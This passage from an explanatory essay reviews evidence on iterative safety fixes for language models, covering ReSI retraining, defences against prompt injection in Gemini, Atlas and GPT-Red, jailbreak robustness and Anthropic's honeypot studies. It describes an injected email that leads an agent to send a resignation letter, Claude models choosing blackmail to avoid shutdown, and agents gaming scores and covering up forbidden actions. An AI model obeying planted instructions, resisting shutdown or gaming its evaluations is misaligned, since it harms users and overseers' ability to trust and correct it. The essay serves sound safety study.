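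For the last two conditions, ReSI compares each version with the original model, which prevents small losses from adding up over many rounds. If fewer than 5% of attacks already succeed on the usual requests, a new version must instead improve against a harder attack method called H-CoT, without getting more than two points worse on the usual requests. ReSI keeps the passing version with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops. It also stops after a set number of rounds, three by default.

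In the second round for Alibaba's Qwen model, one version failed the gate because it answered only 92% of the instruction-following prompts correctly, compared with 98% for the original. ReSI then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The score recovered to 96%, H-CoT attacks succeeded less often than before, and the new version passed.

But 50 requests are too few to enforce a three-point limit reliably. Suppose the original model answers all 50 harmless requests, while a new version would answer only 95% of such requests in the long run. The new version has a 28% chance of answering at least 49 of the 50 and passing. Trying many versions makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck.

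Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models. Their best evidence comes from X-Teaming, in which other models plan an attack and adapt it over several turns of conversation. ReSI did not use X-Teaming for training or for choosing between versions. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 86.01% to 31.45%.

| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
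|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

All four models resisted X-Teaming attacks better than the well-known models that Zheng and colleagues tested: GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Attacks on those models succeeded between 56.7% and 84.9% of the time. But at least one in six X-Teaming attacks still succeeded against each of the four models after ReSI had stopped. ReSI stops when its own methods no longer produce a version that passes, so it can stop while a model still has serious weaknesses.

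The success rates also depend on a strict definition of success. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted. An answer with clearly prohibited content could get a 4 if it didn't fully do what the attacker wanted, so the true share of harmful answers is probably higher, both for the well-known models and for the four that ReSI trained.

The success rate of H-CoT attacks fell even more sharply, from 72–100% to 0–18%. This drop is weaker evidence because ReSI could use H-CoT results to choose between versions, and the requests overlapped with those in the final test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not independent. They chose a Qwen version on which 4% of H-CoT attacks succeeded, and their final result for Qwen is also 4%.

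They give no benchmark results for individual rounds, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's third round, for example, achieved much.

### Safin-1.5

The Safin Team's *Safin-1.5* (2026) comes from the Shanghai laboratory that led the work on ReSI. It combines ReSI with a change to the model's structure that should stop later training from undoing one kind of fix. The developers moved much of Safin-1's hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity into separate parts of the network, which they keep during training but delete from the released version.

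In one comparison, deleting parts of a model had a more lasting effect than a standard method of making a model forget. After the same further training on ordinary data, the model treated with the standard method went back to answering 81.7% of questions about hazardous biology correctly, almost as many as the original's 82.6%. The model with the deleted parts got 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. After ReSI training as well, the finished Safin-1.5 got 43.7%.

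Results on other measures were mixed. X-Teaming attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on Safin-1.5, compared with 43.4% on Safin-1 after ReSI alone, but the success rate of H-CoT attacks rose from 6% to 14%. On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, the number that succeeded rose from one (0.25%) on the original Safin-1 to five (1.25%). Safin-1.5 answered only 86.8% of harmless requests, a lower rate than Safin-1 or any of the same four well-known models.

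Before the ReSI training, the restructured model had answered 95.2% of them, so the rate fell by 8.4 percentage points. ReSI's gate allows a drop of only three points by default, but its small sample may have missed most of the decline.

The developers also tried A3, an automated training method from Anthropic, on the restructured model. H-CoT attacks succeeded as often after A3 as after ReSI, and the other safety results were close. ReSI's main advantage in this case was that it reduced instruction following less. The score fell from 92.6% to 87.1% with ReSI, compared with 72.5% with A3.

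### Repetition or more data?

A fair test of repetition would train two models on the same number of failures. For one model, testers would find all the failures in the original version. For the other, they would find them in batches, and the developers would retrain the model after each batch.

Of these studies, the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closest. Some workers faced an unchanged model and others faced one that the researchers updated between rounds. Both groups had the same task and produced similar amounts of usable data (7,102 and 6,911 sentences), so the updating was the main difference between them. Updating the model produced better training data, and the difference on the experts' questions was statistically significant (p < 0.05). A newer model trained on the same sentences got 85.8% of the questions right with data from the updated model, about 8% fewer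 errors than with data from the unchanged one (84.6% right). With ordinary sentences it got 83.1%, so nearly half of the total gain over ordinary data came from updating the model.

There is good reason to expect this benefit, because workers can keep using the same trick on a model that stays the same, whereas fixing its common failures forces them to look for rarer ones. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the sentences aimed at the updated model became grammatically more complex over the rounds, while those aimed at the unchanged model did not. People attacking the offensive-message classifier also used less profanity and more negation by the third round.

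How far this applies to safety is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues studied a task with clear right answers, using ten paragraphs, and the benefit did not carry over to other test sets. People trying to get harmful content from a chatbot have far more options than workers writing sentences about a paragraph.

None of the safety studies fully separates the effect of repeated rounds from other factors. Dinan and colleagues compared training on attacks with training on an equal amount of ordinary messages, but they had no group of workers who kept attacking the original classifier. Ziegler and colleagues also kept the amount of training data constant, but they introduced a new kind of attack in every round, so the improvement could have come from the variety of attacks. Ge and colleagues had no single-round control, and they used extra techniques to obtain good answers in the first and last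 rounds. They found that loosening their standards to admit more training examples didn't reliably make the model safer, which suggests that the amount of data was not all that mattered.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, models that went through more rounds also trained on more data. DeepSeek trained on 8,400 examples in each of its three rounds, and Safin-1 trained on 6,716 in its only round. After that one round, the success rate of H-CoT attacks on Safin-1 fell from 82% to 6%.

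Repetition probably helps, but the best evidence comes from outside safety research, where the benefit was modest. ReSI's developers could test the effect on safety more directly by training the original DeepSeek model once on 25,200 examples, all based on attacks against that model, and comparing the result with their three-round version on X-Teaming.

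## Do the cycles keep up with attackers who adapt?

Attackers change their methods when a developer blocks one, unlike rural children, who don't change their accents when a developer retrains a speech recogniser to understand them. Developers have made successful attacks on their models rarer and harder to find, but skilled testers can usually still find one.

### Accidents and attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes safety in normal use from security against people who deliberately cause failures. In its example, how often a battery fails by itself is a matter of safety, and how easily someone can make it fail remotely is a matter of security.

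A low average failure rate is reassuring for ordinary customers, but not for defending against attackers. Suppose an agent has 1,000 failure modes, each of which occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and developers fix 990 of them. Ordinary customers will now see a failure in only one conversation in 10,000. But an attacker needs to find only one of the ten remaining modes, and may then be able to trigger it in every conversation. The repairs still help by making the attacker's search longer.

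For the same reason, a model tested only on old attacks looks more secure than it is. Its developer has usually trained it to resist those attacks, and a capable attacker will try something else.

Much of the recent evidence concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an agent asked to write an out-of-office reply read an email containing instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter, and it sent one. This is an *indirect* injection, because the instructions came from a third party. In a *direct* injection, the person talking to the model tries to override its developer's instructions. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a model to break its rules against harmful content.

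Shi and colleagues explain that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because models don't perfectly separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

### Old attacks and new ones on Gemini

Google's work on Gemini shows that testing a model against old attacks can be misleading. For Gemini 2.5, Google used automated attackers to generate prompt injections that worked in made-up conversations about email and other tools. It then trained the model on answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

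Shi and colleagues first tested the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, with 1,799 prompts containing injections that had worked against Gemini 2.0. They then used three attack methods to develop new injections against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often attacks made the model give away private information. For the new attacks, it gives the result of the most successful method.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
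|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Attacks developed against each model, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Attacks developed against each model, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

The old attacks covered more tools than the new ones, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Still, Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The calendar results may have improved so little because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

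The average success rate of the new attacks, across the three methods and both tools, fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to about 42% on Gemini 2.5. But an attacker would use the most effective method. In the calendar test, one method's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while another method still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, including filters and added warnings. They ran each of the three attack methods against each defence, giving 24 combinations. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it in 16 combinations, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made it harder for the attack program to measure its progress, while leaving the underlying weakness in place. Developers should therefore test with both adapted and unadapted attacks.

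All these tests were on the model alone. Google's products have further safeguards, so the success rates would be different in practice.

### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find and fix injections before criminals use them:

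1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection. A simulator shows it how the Atlas agent would reason and act after reading the injection, and the attacker revises its attempt several times.
2. When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently work.
3. OpenAI also uses the records of these attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

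When OpenAI sees outsiders using an attack, it can add that attack to the same loop. In December 2025, the company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users after its automated attacker found a new class of injections. The attacker also found strategies OpenAI had not seen in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the December update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

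### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that trains together with the models it attacks. In each round, the training program picks a task, such as summarising emails, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as obtaining private data, tries injections on the defending model, and then submits one (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

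GPT-Red earns a reward if its injection achieves the goal, but nothing if the injection is invalid, for instance because it changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the injection and completing the user's task. If it were rewarded for resistance alone, it could do well by refusing to do anything.

The program then updates both models. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeds less often until it finds another kind. OpenAI uses several defenders because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks.

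In a smaller experiment with direct injections, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against attackers that didn't learn. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. Like the 20-round experiment with sentences, this is evidence that failures found in an updated model make better training data.

The full version of GPT-Red used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had done the same for each new release since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red.

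### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It also reports that one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol.

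The last figure is the least informative about new attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on injections from GPT-Red. It also leaves out indirect injections, the kind that hijacked the agent in the resignation example. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, about 75 times the rate in the last figure.

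In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some kinds of task from training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. These attacks were unusually strong, but the results are a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

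In another test, GPT-Red developed new attacks against each model since GPT-5.3, using scenarios it had not trained on from a public competition organised by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Its success rate fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is stronger evidence of progress because the attacker could adapt to each model, although the test again covered only attacks by GPT-Red.

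GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also got a real vending machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. But Wallace and colleagues warn that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

GPT-Red had also trained less on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the model, reports that the new versions resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI was still revising that test and calls the results preliminary, but nothing in them suggests that the progress on injections had carried over.

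The same document shows that a test of known attacks can reveal little. GPT-5.3 Instant resisted 99.8% of known injections in connected services such as email, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. The test barely distinguished the two models, and OpenAI has since dropped it.

Scores on known attacks don't always improve either. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of them, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding tasks when Anthropic tested it against an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour.

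### GPT-6 Astra and outside tests

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In the company's own tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on Astra, and the success rate of direct injections fell to 0.01%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also attacked Astra with its latest automated jailbreakers.

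The security company Gray Swan provided an outside check with 1,810 indirect injections from its competitions in early 2026. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks. But Gray Swan collected the injections before Astra's release, so none were adapted to it. The Gemini results suggest that adapted attacks could succeed considerably more often.

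Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.21%, the attacker would need about 330. That is a large improvement, but a program can easily make 330 attempts unless the developer notices and blocks it.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reports figures from an Anthropic system card published in February 2026. In one test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of the first 25 would almost certainly succeed. The measured chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

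An informal challenge had a more encouraging result. People emailed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded in 6,000 attempts (Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer and blogger, thinks AI companies' training has made prompt injections much harder. However, the challenge covered only one agent with one secret, and professional attackers might have done better.

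### How much work an attack takes

Another way to measure progress is to time skilled attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for many different harmful requests, in every system they tested.

The experts had to work much harder to break some systems than others. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse, including biological weapons. The experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

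Part of that difference arose because the experts could attack the first system through a weakness that was already public, which a regression suite of known jailbreaks might have caught. For the second, they had to invent a new attack. The institute doesn't name the systems. They may come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show what one company gained from repeated fixes.

UK AISI links the progress to several changes, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. But some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and companies protected their models much better against biological misuse than against most other kinds. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from one competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes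 that the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

ReSI's results on unseen attacks were similar in that far fewer attacks succeeded, but none of the four models could stop them all.

### Can faster cycles reduce the risk if they can't remove it?

In its account of Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also says that a fast response loop can substantially reduce the real risk.

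The first claim is well supported. Shi and colleagues argue that developers can't list every possible attack, and Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Both claims can be true, since attacks can become rarer without disappearing. Faster fixes should also help. An injection that fools one user's agent may fool many others that run on the same model, so an attacker can reuse it until the developer fixes the problem. If the attacker uses it at a steady rate, halving the time to a fix halves the number of victims.

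However, OpenAI's evidence for the second claim comes from tests. TechRepublic points out that the success rates are not the probability of a real breach. The real risk also depends on how many attacks people attempt and how much damage each one does. Astra's success rate for indirect injections is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 18 times as many attempts would lead to about as many successful attacks. Each attack could also do more damage as users give agents access to more accounts. To show that the loop reduces real harm, OpenAI would need to publish the number of successful attacks on users over time and how long each fix took.

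Some security researchers think the loop doesn't solve the main problem. In Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argues that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

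This is a strong argument for restricting agents' permissions, but not for abandoning the loop. Training makes an attack less likely to succeed, while restrictions limit the damage when one does, even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before. Atlas already has some restrictions. Users can run the agent without logging in to their accounts, and OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email. In the resignation example, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the letter.

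## Does a fix work beyond the cases it was made for?

Gemini 2.5 resisted old prompt injections much better than new ones. A similar problem arises without an attacker, because developers train a model on the failures they know about and hope it will also behave well in other situations.

### Two repairs with the same score

Suppose the customer service agent makes false promises because it reads an outdated policy document, from a time when the company refunded anyone who complained. Customers have reported 40 of these promises, all about late parcels. One team fine-tunes the model on the 40 conversations with corrected answers. Another team replaces the document with the current policy. Here are some invented results:

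| Test | Fine-tuning on the 40 conversations | Replacing the document |
|---|---|---|
| False promises in the 40 reported conversations | 0 | 0 |
| False promises in 200 new conversations about damaged parcels and cancelled orders | 50 | 2 |
| Refunds wrongly refused in 50 conversations about late parcels that do qualify | 35 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model now refuses a refund whenever a customer mentions a late parcel, but it still follows the old policy on most other subjects. Replacing the old policy document removes the cause, so it also corrects mistakes nobody has reported, such as a wrong deadline for returns.

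A language model's recurring failures usually come from its training, where the cause is much harder to find than it would be in a single document. Developers can get some idea of whether they have fixed the cause by testing the model on cases unlike the ones they trained it on. If the model improves on those too, the fix has probably changed something that all the cases have in common.

### Editing single facts

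Researchers met a simple form of this problem when they tried to change individual facts in a model without retraining it on everything else. If an edit changes a singer's nationality from American to British, the model should also give a new answer when asked for the capital of the singer's country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues called such consequences *ripple effects* and built a benchmark to measure them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They found that well-known editing methods often failed to update the related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

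*RIPPLECOT* (2024) found that edited models do worse on questions that require more steps of reasoning from the new fact. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to work out what else an edit should change, still describes combining a new fact with existing chains of reasoning as the hardest part.

Facts are an easy case because logic determines what should follow from them. It is less clear what should follow from teaching a model not to blackmail someone.

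### Training on the test, or on reasons

Anthropic had to deal with that question after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways to fix this, mostly by further training Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. (A base model has been through pre-training only.)

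The failure was measured with *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The three honeypots let the model blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix of training on very similar scenarios. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%.

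They then changed how they produced the examples. While Claude was writing its answers, they gave it extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the new answers worked much better than training on the earlier ones. The new answers were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored it.

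The most efficient training set contained no honeypots. In its conversations, a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The table gives sizes in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size | Average rate of misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
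| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models did about equally well on the honeypots, but their results differed on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on such audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

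Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

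Training on data unlike the test was not enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the original failure came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the honeypots the model acted on its own and used tools. They think Claude treated these unfamiliar scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which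 fits this explanation.

If fiction contributed to the problem, training on better stories might reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on some general chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The 19% isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because it covers only blackmail and the experiment began with a base model.

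The improvement from the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training aimed to make the model harmless. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training made the model improve faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic both made the fixes and ran the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of their training data, so the lowest honeypot rates may partly come from choosing data that happened to suit those scenarios. They say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that their tests can't rule out serious misconduct in other situations.

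They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. For a broad problem, training a model on cases like those in the test carries the extra risk that the test will stop detecting the underlying problem while most of it remains.

### Ten failures and an automated search for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find fixes that work beyond the cases they were made for. *Alignment* means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, checked the scores and tried again.

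Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a method takes a model from resisting 60% of prompt injections to resisting 90%, it has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to full resistance. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by fixing the failure on only some of the benchmarks.

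They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's score on tests of knowledge, maths or following instructions. The best results appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
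| Deception | Says something false under pressure although it knows the truth | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
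| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. To see whether the fixes worked beyond those benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested each failure on a second benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The method that scored highest in the table also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

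They then chose one of the leading methods for each failure, partly by its score on the hidden benchmark, and tested it further. The improvement held when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also held for almost every failure when they tested the methods with Petri, a program in which another model plays out difficult situations over one, three or five turns. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because they weren't used to choose the methods.

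One of the methods against deception shows how training examples can discourage a superficial fix. The model sometimes repeated a false claim from its prompt, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training it to ignore added text might have made it ignore legitimate instructions too. The agent instead made pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model could get both right only by responding to whether the statement was true.

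### How a narrow fix looks in an experiment

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with only one benchmark for the agents to improve on. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model did slightly worse than before.

A repeat of this experiment for jailbreaks used three teams of agents, each working on a different benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't used was close to zero. This is good evidence that a fix made for one test of a failure can have almost no effect on results on other tests of the same failure.

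Using several benchmarks didn't completely solve the problem. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods scored 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7 (lower is safer). On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all the improvement in audit scores came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The later gains on the benchmarks may have been partly specific to those benchmarks, or the small models may have had little room left to improve, but four methods for each failure are too few to tell.

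Some agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, trying to raise their scores without improving the model. They usually resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these methods became the reported fix for a failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

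However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison may therefore reflect the value of repeated testing more than the quality of the ideas. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

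### Why "well-characterized" matters

The earlier title said that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later one drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers can already measure with benchmarks or automated audits. The agents work by trying to improve a score, so they can't use this method on a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

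Even for known failures, a benchmark only approximates what happens in real use. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with no more than about seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They also didn't check whether the fixes still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In a test of the approach on a much more capable model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent had been using Petri to choose the training data, so the result is stronger evidence that it could improve that score with relatively few examples than that the improvement would carry over to anything else.

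When research can't be scored well, people have to judge it themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could then lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Does alignment training generalise poorly?

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

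This is compatible with much of what the two studies found. Training on scenarios like the honeypots didn't improve audit results, and raising scores on one benchmark did little for scores on others. Kutasov and colleagues also report a sign that training on Claude's character had not fully worked. Their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Opus 4.5 did this to some extent.

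The successes don't contradict Lindsey either, because "often" allows for exceptions. Both studies tried many approaches and highlighted the best ones, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. Chen and colleagues' successful fixes also reduced a known failure on new tests of that same failure, which is easier than giving a model good character in every situation.

Lindsey's account is harder to reconcile with the hope that Kutasov and colleagues' methods will be enough for future models. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking real people's systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into tracing such behaviour to its causes, partly by examining a model's internal activity. That could help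 developers find what to fix without guessing from test scores.

### Choosing a fix and testing how far it carries

Training on good explanations of why an action is right, together with documents and stories that describe good conduct, has the best evidence of working beyond the cases it was made for, though that evidence comes from one company's models. Choosing a fix by its results on several different tests of the same failure also has good evidence, though mainly from small models. The evidence for training on near-copies of a single test is much weaker. When the cause lies outside the model, as with the outdated refund policy, removing that cause is usually better than any of these methods.

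A developer can check whether a fix is narrow by comparing the share of the gap it closes on two tests, one that closely resembles the training examples and one that involves the same failure in a different setting. If the training examples are chats about late parcels, the second test might have the agent handle a cancelled order by email, using the company's payment software. A fix that closes 90% of the gap on the first test and 5% on the second has mostly taught the model to handle familiar cases.

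The old version has to fail the second test fairly often, or there will be no room for improvement. Like the tests of Claude's web searches, the test should also cover the opposite mistake, which here is refusing customers with late parcels who are owed a refund. As with any held-out test, the developer shouldn't use it to choose the fix, and the model shouldn't be able to recognise it easily.

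## Can fixing one failure cause another?

The refund agent's fix created a new failure. Fine-tuning it on 40 conversations changed its answers in others that it used to get right, and it began refusing every customer with a late parcel. Updates to language models routinely have this effect, and so do changes to the software around them.

### Why a change is hard to confine

Because a language model uses the same weights for everything, a training step that corrects one answer slightly changes the probabilities of many others.

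The size of this side effect can be estimated. For each example, the training program calculates how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Call this list of slopes g. If the program takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on a new example, the loss on some other example changes by about

change in loss ≈ −η × (g_new · g_other)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. The other example improves too if the sum is positive and gets worse if it is negative. With billions of weights, the sum is rarely exactly zero, but most of the effects are too small to change an answer.

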